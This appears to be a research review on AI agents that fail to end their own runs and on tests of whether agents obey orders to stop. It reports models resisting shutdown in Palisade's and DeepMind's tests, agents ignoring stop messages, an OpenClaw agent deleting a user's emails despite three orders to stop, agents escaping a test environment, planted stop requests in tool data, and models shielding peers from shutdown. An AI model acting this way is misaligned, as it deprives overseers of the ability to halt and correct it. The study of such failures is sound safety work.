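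In Churchill's summary, a global financial services provider gave an agent permission to read and change internal billing databases so that it could reconcile anomalies in the accounting ledger. When the agent came across a corrupted null value, it called a formatting tool to handle the record. The tool failed, and the agent kept trying to force a correction. In under an hour, with no attacker involved, it made more than 15,000 paid calls to outside services, ran up about $50,000 in charges and disrupted live business transactions.

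The loop seems to have been more complicated than one agent retrying one step. An agent that waits two seconds for each reply can make at most 1,800 calls in an hour, so 15,000 would take it more than eight hours. Many calls must have run in parallel, or each must have returned very quickly. Churchill calls the loop "recursive", which would fit attempts that start further attempts, but he mentions only one agent. If the calls account for the whole bill, they cost about $3.33 each on average.

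Churchill argues that the harness should have checked a hard limit before every paid action. He gives the example of a limit that stops the agent at call 200. At the average price, the loop would then have cost about $670. A spending alert would have been less useful because it reports money already spent. He also recommends that an agent stop and ask for help when it meets an error it can't resolve, and that it propose changes to a ledger instead of making them. This last measure wouldn't have ended the loop, but it would have protected the transactions.

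His claim that no amount of adversarial testing would have caught the problem is less convincing. A developer can give an agent a corrupted record and a broken tool before deployment and see whether it stops. The repair experiment by Chen and colleagues did much the same and exposed the same kind of failure, so a developer could have foreseen the accounting agent's behaviour, even if not this particular null value.

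The case also shows why the speed of a loop matters. Wiggers's *AI Agents with Cloud Credentials Are Outrunning Billing Guardrails* reports practitioners' warning that cloud billing data lag about a day behind what agents spend. If the accounting agent had continued at the same rate until a day-old bill revealed the loop, the charges would have reached $1.2 million. Providers' usage limits would probably have stopped it sooner, but an operator who relies on them lets the provider choose the limit.

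### Too many subagents and endless searches

Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (June 2025) describes a system in which a lead agent and subagents, all Claude models, research a question. Together they can process far more text than one model could hold at once. The lead agent saves its plan to a separate memory because the harness cuts off its conversation when it exceeds 200,000 tokens. An agent that lost its plan this way could easily repeat work it had already delegated.

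The programmer Simon Willison quotes Anthropic's developers as recalling that early agents started 50 subagents for simple questions, searched the web "endlessly for nonexistent sources", and distracted each other with too many updates.

The 50 subagents are a case of excessive work. Suppose a user asks for the capital of Australia, and each of 50 subagents makes three searches. That makes 150 searches where one would do, even though every subagent stopped when it had its answer, and so did the lead agent. Better stopping rules for the individual agents would therefore prevent little of this extra work. The lead agent needs to better estimate how much work a question requires, or the harness needs to limit the number of subagents.

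The search for a source that doesn't exist is an overrun on an impossible task. The agent can never be certain that the source doesn't exist, since the next search could always find it. This makes the impossibility harder to recognize than in the repair experiment with the read-only folder, where the error message and the file's ownership showed that the task couldn't be done. "Endlessly" probably means "far too long", since every search eventually ends when someone closes the program or the money runs out.

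Anthropic's developers say prompts are their main way to improve these behaviours. Prompts could plausibly control the number of subagents, since an instruction can tie effort to the difficulty of the question. They seem less likely to prevent useless searches, because in the search experiment by Zhang and colleagues, a written stopping rule worked less reliably than one enforced by the harness. That comparison is only suggestive, since Anthropic's agents used different models and prompts.

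The passage shows that these failures occurred in early versions of a system that was still being developed for users, but it doesn't show that users encountered them.

### Spending without a loop

A large bill is poor evidence that an agent was stuck in a loop. Wiggers mentions an agent that rented $6,531 worth of oversized cloud infrastructure in 24 hours in May, in an incident connected with DN42, a hobbyist network. Rented machines keep costing money until someone shuts them down, even if the agent that ordered them has stopped. A limit on the number of turns offers little protection in such a case, because an agent can order an expensive machine in a single turn.

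Wiggers also describes a three-person agency that received a $14,000 bill for one day of Amazon's cloud service. Attackers had stolen its access keys and used them to run Claude models. Nothing in the case indicates that an agent misjudged when to stop.

Agents can exhaust other resources in the same way. In another test by Shapira and colleagues, a researcher asked two agents to remember all their conversations with her, and each kept a file that grew with every exchange. She then sent more than ten emails with attachments of about 10 megabytes each, and after the tenth the email server stopped working normally. The agents had no limit on storage and didn't warn their owner. There was no loop, since a person triggered every step.

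### How the cases compare

| Case | Agents | Loop? | What should have ended it | What ended it | Who noticed, and how |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated email replies | One | Yes, across many short runs | A record of answered emails | New instructions, finally to answer only unread emails | The researchers, while refining the instruction |
| False alarm with Flux | Two, plus a user | No | The user's silence | The owner took Flux offline | The owner, who mistook it for an infinite loop |
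| File-monitoring scripts | One | Yes, in the scripts | An end date for the monitoring | Not stated | The researcher, who had requested the monitoring |
| Flux and its "twin" | Two | Briefly | Recognising its own messages | Flux, after about six minutes | Ash, from the messages, but it didn't intervene |
| Mutual relay | Two | An open-ended exchange | Nothing in the instruction | The agents, after about an hour | The researcher, who had set it up |
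| Accounting agent | One mentioned | Yes | A cap on calls or failed attempts | Not stated in Churchill's summary | Not stated in Churchill's summary |
| Search for nonexistent sources | Part of a team | Probably | A judgement that the source doesn't exist, or a cap | Developers worked on the prompts for later runs | Anthropic's developers, while building the system |
| Fifty subagents | More than fifty | No | A limit on delegation | Developers worked on the prompts for later runs | Anthropic's developers, while building the system |

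Only some of these failures depend on having several agents. The email and monitoring cases each involved one agent, and so did the most expensive failure, as far as the published details show. The relay and Flux's confusion required a shared channel, and both ended without outside help. These cases are too few and too varied to show that teams recover better than single agents, particularly because the researcher was trying to provoke loops in one case, while the accounting failure occurred during ordinary work.

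The table probably overrepresents dramatic failures, because people have more reason to write about a $50,000 bill than about a loop that reached a cap after costing three dollars. Reports can also exaggerate when people infer a loop from a stream of messages. The owner who took Flux offline made that mistake, and the first version of the paper overstated the relay's duration by a factor of about 200. Both errors came to light because the researchers checked what had happened in the conversation. The accounting case can't be checked the same way because it has no public log.

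Shapira and colleagues wanted to show that certain failures exist, for which one counterexample is enough, and they say explicitly that they weren't trying to estimate failure rates. Estimating a rate would require counting comparable runs as well as failures. An operator would view the failure of the financial company's agent quite differently if it had reconciled a million records before reaching the corrupted one than if it had reconciled a hundred.

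## What these failures suggest about stops imposed from outside

How well an agent recognizes that its task is over doesn't show whether it will obey an order to stop. Researchers have directly tested how agents respond to such orders, but nearly always with single agents rather than teams.

### Palisade's shutdown tests

The best-known tests come from Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation that published its first results in 2025. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) describes the full study, by Schlatter and colleagues. Thirteen models solved mathematics problems and ran a command to fetch each new one. Partway through, they received a warning that running the command again would start a script that shut them down. Schlatter and colleagues counted a model as resisting if it still answered later problems.

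OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted shutdown in 88–95% of runs. Thorstad finds this unsurprising, because the models had a task to complete and no reason to think that the shutdown mattered more. When the user's message told the models to comply with a shutdown, resistance fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate was still 67% when the message clarified that the shutdown should go ahead even if it interrupted the task, but fell to 2% when the message gave shutdown priority over everything else.

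Thorstad argues that these results are weak evidence about dangerous situations. The task involved no significant harm, and once the models had clear instructions, most of the remaining resistance came from one of the thirteen models.

### The dispute over ambiguous instructions

Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* describes a similar test on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The model had to collect tasks one at a time and submit all its answers at the end. The third task came with a warning that requesting the next one would shut the model down, before it had submitted anything. The researchers counted only an immediate request for the next task as compliance, so a model that tried to submit its answers first failed.

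By this strict measure, Gemini complied in 7% of 1,000 episodes. When the researchers told it in advance to allow a shutdown, it complied in 84%. When they added that this instruction took precedence over all others, and that it should keep requesting tasks, it complied every time. It still complied every time when they told it a newer model would replace it. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied in all 500 samples under both of these clearer instructions. Even with no failures in 1,000 episodes, the true failure rate could be as high as about 0.3%.

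The clearer wording both settled which instruction had priority and explained how to comply. Some of the earlier failures were attempts to comply, in which Gemini made no further request because it took silence to be the way to accept a shutdown.

In a control experiment, the researchers used the original instructions again but sent the shutdown order only after the model had submitted its answers. All three models complied every time. In this setting, they resisted a stop only when it would have kept them from finishing a task.

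The DeepMind researchers conclude that ambiguous instructions explain the behaviour better than a survival drive does. They also report that 33% of the episodes where Gemini didn't comply included speculation that the shutdown message was a trick and part of the real challenge. This share rose to 89% among the fewer failures that remained after the advance instruction.

Palisade's researchers reply that they never claimed the models had a survival drive, and that they also attribute the resistance largely to a drive to finish the task. They disagree that clear instructions solve the problem, because the wording about precedence didn't eliminate resistance in every model they tested. They add that finding a prompt that removes a behaviour proves little because it is easy to do. The DeepMind researchers tested Palisade's clarified prompts in the DeepMind setting and found them less effective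 than DeepMind's prompts, which they take as further evidence that small differences in wording matter a great deal.

Palisade also varied whether the explicit instruction to allow shutdown appeared in the user's message or in the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before it. This may explain why second-hand accounts of the study differ. *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* (Munirathinam, 2026) reports resistance of up to 97% even with the instruction, while Thorstad's highest figure with it is 72%.

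A reader of the DeepMind post objected that "ambiguity" misses the point. The reader argued that a model that sees a shutdown as an obstacle to its task is already reasoning in the way that worries safety researchers, and that an explicit instruction merely outweighs that reasoning for now. A co-author of the post replied that the results show only narrow reasoning about the task, not a general wish to keep running. Even that narrow reasoning matters to an operator whenever the instructions don't cover the stop.

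### Stop requests in the middle of a run

Newer tests use ordinary work instead of a purpose-built puzzle. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) inserts a stop request into the log of a recorded run and records how a model continues. It tests seven models on software repairs, command-line tasks and real developers' sessions, using six wordings of the request at ten points in each run, for 63,000 tests in all. The model can stop, postpone, refuse, or first ask the harness to check whether the request carries the operator's digital signature.

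With this check available, the models failed to comply with 0.8% of stop requests during repairs, 3.6% during command-line tasks and 1.4% in the developers' sessions. Biyani and colleagues also tested plain-text requests that nobody could verify. In a further test, they hid an unauthorised stop request in files and query results that the agent had to read. The agent was supposed to ignore it and keep working. The table gives the results for command-line tasks.

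| Model | Did not comply, signature check available | Did not comply, no check | Stopped by a planted request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

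Fable 5 ignored almost a quarter of the unverifiable requests to stop, none of the verifiable ones, and all but one of the planted ones. This looks much more like caution about who was giving the order than reluctance to stop. Gemini seldom disobeyed a genuine request, but nearly anyone who could add text to its input could stop it.

Suspicion doesn't explain every failure, because some models confirmed that the signature was genuine and still didn't stop. Multiplying the published shares gives a rate below 1% of tests in each setting. The models' stated reasons included putting the task first and being nearly finished. In the repair tasks, non-compliance rose from 0.3% near the start of a run to 1.2% near the end. When Kimi was ordered to stop because the token budget was running low, it treated the order as a deadline and wrote, "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget".

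An operator who watches only for refusals would miss most failures to comply. In the runs without a signature check, 77% of the responses that didn't comply contained no refusal or request for delay, and the agent kept working.

Munirathinam tested stop requests in live runs. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini had to check a server's disk, memory and load and then write a summary. After the first or second command, they received an order to halt, either at the end of the command's output or as a message in the conversation. Neither model stopped in any of 40 runs. They never mentioned the order when it appeared in the output. When it came as a message, they acknowledged it all 20 times, but only after finishing the check. Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped in 16 of 20 runs in the same set-up with the order in the output.

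Munirathinam counts an agent as failing when it ignores an order in a command's output, while Biyani and colleagues do so when it obeys an unauthorised order in its data. Both standards are reasonable because the first order was genuine and the second wasn't, but an agent that sees only the text may be unable to tell them apart. The runs in which GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini acknowledged the order in the conversation and continued anyway are therefore better evidence of disobedience than the runs in which they overlooked it.

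People also interrupt agents to change a task. *When Users Change Their Mind* (2026) tested six models on web tasks in which the user added to, revised or withdrew part of the request midway. Even capable agents often kept working from the old request. A model can therefore accept an interruption and still act on an outdated idea of what the user wants.

### An inbox and three orders to stop

In February 2026, an OpenClaw agent started bulk-deleting emails from the real inbox of Summer Yue, director of AI alignment at Meta. She had asked it to suggest which emails to archive or delete, and to do nothing until she approved. This had worked on a small test inbox. Willison reproduces her account and describes her screenshot of the conversation. At 6:00 p.m. she asked the agent what it was doing. Over the next three minutes she wrote "Do not do that", "Stop don't do anything" and "STOP OPENCLAW".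 The agent kept executing commands, and she had to run to the computer that hosted it.

Yue says that her real inbox was so large that the harness had to summarise the conversation, and that her instruction to wait for approval got lost in the process. This would explain why the agent started deleting, but not why three later orders failed to stop it.

The harness may have held those messages back until the agent finished its current work. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026) lists this as one of the standard ways to handle a message that arrives during a run. Alternatively, the model may have received the orders and carried on. The two explanations need different fixes, because a more obedient model would not help if the messages never reached it.

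According to Tom's Hardware, readers told Yue that OpenClaw's code recognises a plain "stop". If they were right, that one word would have made the harness halt the agent, whereas her longer messages left the model to decide whether to stop. A frightened user can't be expected to know that the two kinds of message are handled differently.

According to Gizmodo, the agent later wrote that it remembered the approval rule and had violated it. This is weak evidence against Yue's explanation, because a model can write such a confession after the user reminds it of the rule, whether or not the rule was in its conversation during the deletions.

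The extent of the damage is also uncertain. OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), an AI-generated summary, reports that the agent deleted hundreds of emails, while AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* states that it reportedly tried to delete them.

The agent's commands show that it planned to keep looping until it had cleared everything old. It had not yet reached that goal, so this was not an overrun. The stop imposed from outside failed even though nothing was wrong with the run's own stopping condition.

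### Do such teams need imposed stops more?

Termination failures could bear on stops imposed from outside in several ways. The simplest is that if teams of agents often can't end their own runs, someone else has to.

Teams of agents often miss the right moment to stop. The annotated logs show this for the systems that researchers chose to study, and the experiments show the same failure in single agents. Neither shows how often it happens in systems in everyday use.

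The second premise, that only an outside stop can end a run once its own conditions have failed, is true only if the run has no working hard bound. The ribbon conversation would have ended at 15 messages with nobody watching. The premise holds for the background scripts that OpenClaw agents left running, and for the 68 loops that Hou and colleagues confirmed in published code if the models never take the exit. An outside stop also doesn't help a run that ended too early or two idle agents waiting for each other, because both need a restart.

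When a team of agents does need to be stopped from outside, the need is often urgent. The accounting agent in Mandiant's report spent about $50,000 in under an hour. At that rate, an operator who took ten minutes to notice and react would have saved most of the money but still lost more than $8,000. A limit on paid calls would have stopped the spending sooner, without anyone watching. The best response to a team that can't end its own run is usually a hard limit, with an outside stop as a backup.

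Operators also need imposed stops when a run's own ending works, as in Yue's case. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) describes a much larger example. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment, and some 700 of them compromised the infrastructure of the AI company Hugging Face. Hugging Face blocked the intrusion but couldn't halt the agents themselves, because it didn't know where they were. OpenAI traced the intrusion to its own agents four days later.

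Perez also had two language models classify 1,213 incidents of AI harm and found no stop in roughly 80% of them. For agentic systems, the missing element was mostly the technical capacity to stop. Incident collections leave out many cases where someone stopped a system before it did harm, so they probably make successful stops look rarer than they are.

The argument that outside stops are needed therefore holds for teams without hard bounds. It does not show whether such a stop would work.

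### Defects that would also spoil an imposed stop

The link would be stronger if the faults that prevent a run from ending itself also blocked a stop from outside. They would do so only if that stop depended on the faulty part. Whether it does varies with the fault and the kind of stop.

An agent can lose an order to stop when it loses part of its history, in the same way that it loses track of when its task is complete. Suppose a user tells an agent to stop deleting files and only list them. If the harness later summarises the conversation and omits this instruction, the agent may go back to deleting. Joshi proposes restoring standing rules from their source after every summary and keeping the user's typed messages word for word, as far as space allows. Stopping the process avoids the problem until someone restarts it. Joshi notes that a marker left by a crash can survive a deliberate stop,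 so the restarted harness resumes the work the user had stopped.

The agents that overlooked Munirathinam's halt order in a command's output failed in the same way as an agent that overlooks another agent's message. This fault affects only stops that a model has to read. Munirathinam also tested a harness that searched every tool result for the halt order and ended the loop itself. It stopped all 120 runs across six models. When stopping was left to the models, they stopped in 28 of 120 runs on the same task, and 20 of those were Gemini's. Munirathinam points out that the harness's perfect score follows from its design, but that is the advantage of a stop that doesn't depend on the model.

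If no agent in a team has clear authority to declare the work finished, the team may also have no rule about whose stop order counts. The results for Fable 5 suggest that such a rule can matter more than an agent's willingness to stop. When a stop order reaches a worker through an orchestrator, the worker has to trust both the original order and the orchestrator. A signature that the harness can check would help, but Biyani and colleagues tested this only with single agents.

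A halt imposed by the harness can miss the running loop just as a message can. CloudWeGo's *Agent Cancel and TurnLoop Quick Start* says that cancellation reaches only the top agent by default, and that developers must enable a separate option to include sub-agents. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that sub-agents can therefore keep running unseen after someone terminates their supervisor. A turn limit that covers only the orchestrator also fails to limit its sub-agents.

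Joshi found a smaller version in Crewroom, Joshi's own desktop harness. In all three tests, the user pressed the interrupt keys while the agent was running a 30-second command. The harness immediately recorded the command as aborted, but the command finished and had its full effect. The model would then have continued from a false record. A stop can also race with other events. If an approval request is still on the screen after the stop, a late click on "Allow" may carry out the step that the user meant to prevent.

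### AutoGen's two ways of stopping a team

Microsoft's AutoGen toolkit shows that a stop imposed from outside can depend closely on the mechanism for ordinary endings. A program outside the run can trigger a graceful stop, called external termination, typically through a stop button in a chat window. The code is in Microsoft's *autogen_agentchat.conditions*. Microsoft lists external termination alongside the message cap and the stop phrase, and in a group chat the harness checks all of them together, after an agent has responded.

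When the harness checks for a stop request between turns, the agent finishes its current response before stopping, which is sometimes too late. If an agent is deleting forty files within one response and the user clicks the stop button after the third deletion, the other 37 deletions still go ahead. If a command hangs and the response never arrives, the harness never reaches the check.

External termination can also fail because of a developer's mistake. If the developer uses AND to combine the external stop condition with one that checks for an approval phrase, the stop button works only after the reviewer has approved the work, when it is presumably no longer needed.

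Nested teams can create a more serious problem. AutoGen lets a whole team join a group chat as a single agent. According to its documentation, the outer team checks its termination conditions only after a participant has responded, and an inner team responds when its own run ends. If the inner run never ends, the outer team's graceful stop never takes effect.

AutoGen's other method is cancellation, which stops the task immediately. Microsoft's *Source code for autogen_agentchat.teams._group_chat._base_group_chat* warns that this may leave the team in an inconsistent state and may not reset the termination condition. A team restarted after a cancellation could therefore begin with part of its message limit already used up.

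In the code, "stopped" can also mean different things. When a team uses AutoGen's built-in runtime, the part of the program that delivers messages, the code waits for the runtime to become idle before marking the team as no longer running, but it skips this wait if the developer has supplied a separate runtime. An operator would then need another way to confirm that the work has ended, which is again the problem of termination detection.

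The shared-defects argument is the best-supported link between the two kinds of stopping, because documentation and tests show the faulty parts directly. It lets us predict where an imposed stop could fail in a particular harness, but not how often, since many overruns have causes that wouldn't affect an imposed stop. For example, a chat can run for hours because a reviewer agent never writes "APPROVED", but a working stop button would still end it after the next message.

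### Do overruns reveal a tendency to resist?

The most worrying possibility is that training has given the models a tendency to continue, which causes overruns and would also make them resist a stop. Chen and colleagues, who ran the repair experiment with the read-only folder, support the first part of this explanation. They describe over-persistence as a side effect of training for completion, in which models earn rewards for code that passes its tests.

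The argument holds only if overruns come from the model rather than the harness, a trained tendency to continue causes them, and that tendency would outweigh an explicit order to stop.

Some overruns clearly don't come from the model. In the ribbon conversation, a script kept sending "Continue" to a model that had correctly given up. With Qwen2.5-Coder, 94 runs in 100 were labeled as missing their ending under ChatDev, compared with 3 in 100 under MetaGPT. A fixed trait of the model can't by itself explain a difference that large.

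The repair experiment is the best evidence that persistence depends on the model. All eight model configurations ran in the same harness, so the models must account for the large differences in persistence. Four of the eight almost never ran out of steps, so persistence is a trait of particular models rather than of language-model agents in general. Experiments in other harnesses can still produce different results, because the same model may persist in one harness and not in another.

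Chen and colleagues' explanation that training gives models a general tendency to continue remains a plausible guess, because they didn't train any models or compare one model before and after training for completion. Gemini 3.1 Pro's results also count against it. The model often ran out of steps on blocked repairs but tended to quit early on the AutoLab tasks, which a model with such a tendency shouldn't often do.

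A tendency to hand in work would fit both results better, and a model with that tendency might also resist a stop that arrives just before it delivers its work. This explanation is consistent with the DeepMind test, where Gemini often tried to submit its answers before the shutdown, and with Kimi's rush to apply its fix. Nobody has tested it against the alternatives either.

Many agents apparently persisted in part because they had no clearly permitted way to leave a task unfinished, which is less troubling than a strong drive to continue. Once the escalation tool let them hand a blocked task back to a person, far fewer runs exhausted the budget, and a strong drive should not give way so easily. The DeepMind researchers similarly found that models stopped more readily when told that shutdown took precedence over the mathematics problems.

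This doesn't work for every model. Qwen3-Coder 30B rarely used the escalation tool, and Grok 4 kept resisting after a fairly clear instruction.

An agent that fails to recognise the end of its task may still obey an explicit order to stop, because obeying doesn't require it to weigh evidence about whether the task is over. Gemini 3.1 Pro, for example, overran in 40.5% of the blocked repair runs, but when it could check the signature, it failed to comply with only 0.6% of stop requests in repair tasks and 1.1% in command-line tasks. Without the check, the figures were 6.7% and 4.0%, still far below its rate of overruns.

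GPT-5.6 Sol is the only other model in both studies. It never used up its steps at a barrier, and it disobeyed less often than Gemini. One would expect this order if overruns and resistance had a common cause, but two models in different harnesses can't establish a correlation.

In the search experiment by Zhang and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 5 was the only agent whose decisions to stop partly followed the evidence, while Claude Haiku 4.5 almost always kept searching. But in Munirathinam's mock task, each model obeyed the halt order in at most 5 of 20 runs. Being better at ending its own work didn't make Sonnet 5 reliable at obeying an order that appeared in a tool's output, though there may have been good reason to distrust an order from that source.

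The control experiment at DeepMind suggests that the type of overrun matters, because all three models accepted a shutdown once they had submitted their answers. An agent that keeps thanking its colleagues after the work is done will probably accept one too, since it has nothing left to finish. An agent struggling with an impossible task still has unfinished work, so it is much more like the models in Palisade's test. Most of the overruns in the team logs have a label that covers both situations, so we can't tell from those counts how many are the worrying kind, in which the agent still has work to finish.

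Models don't always obey an explicit order to stop, though. When a message in the conversation clearly told them to halt, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini acknowledged it and finished their task anyway. Permission to stop is weaker than an order, and in the data-analysis case from *DMAIC-Bench*, most of 13 agents continued even after being told they could stop. These results are a reason not to assume that agents will obey, but they don't show that agents that run too long are more likely to disobey an order to stop.

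A harness can stop an agent regardless of the model's tendency to continue, as long as the harness controls everything the agent has started and the agent can't affect the stopping mechanism. Palisade's test didn't meet the second condition, because the shutdown ran in the environment where the agent was working. The Codex command that outlived its time limit shows how the first condition can fail even when the agent doesn't resist. Such gaps make a tendency to continue more dangerous, because a persistent agent has more chances to start something that a halt would miss.

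Teams add another uncertainty, because stopping one agent may require another agent's help. Fortune (2026) describes research from the University of California on "peer preservation", in which models acted to protect other models from shutdown. They did so more often when they knew that other models existed in the scenario. The researchers suggest that the models may be averse to harming other agents or may have learned the pattern from human data. If the finding carries over to working teams, an operator shouldn't rely on an orchestrator to shut down its workers. This problem would be separate from overruns, since an orchestrator that protects a worker may still be able to finish its own work on time.

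### What each kind of evidence bears on

| Evidence | Need for imposed stops | Shared defects | Tendency to resist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theory of termination detection | Shows that a run may not end without a bound | Shows what it takes to confirm any stop | None |
| Annotated logs | Show overruns in the tested teams | Suggest lost history and ignored messages | Weak, because the harness and the model both contribute |
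| Analysis of program code | Shows loops without a certain end | Shows which limits and cancellations miss part of the work | None |
| Experiments on agents' own stopping | Show overruns on blocked tasks | Show that agents may need a permitted exit | Indirect, from differences between models in one harness |
| Reports from deployed systems | Show that the need arises | Suggest causes, often without a full log | Weak, because other explanations remain |
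| Tests with stop requests | None | Show the effect of channel and authority | Direct, but for single agents and without measuring overruns |

No study appears to have measured both whether agents end their own work and whether they obey an order to stop in the same teams. Munirathinam's experiment comes closest, though it tested single agents, because it includes runs without a halt order. In the cross-vendor comparison, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash each finished all ten of these runs. In the 20 runs per model that contained a halt order, GPT-4o-mini ignored it every time and Gemini obeyed it in 16. But the task was a short server check that gave the models little opportunity to overrun, so the experiment can't show whether models that overrun more also obey less.

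A better test would combine existing methods. Biyani and colleagues can insert a stop request into any recorded run, and Chen and colleagues have marked the step in their blocked runs at which the agent had enough evidence to give up. Researchers could insert the same signed request shortly before and well after that step, then compare each model's compliance with its rate of overruns. If the models that persist longest also disobey most, that would strongly support the idea of a common tendency.

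A test for teams would have to send a stop order to the orchestrator and record whether every worker stopped. It would also need a version in which the harness halts the processes directly. Otherwise, a worker that never received the order would look the same as one that ignored it.
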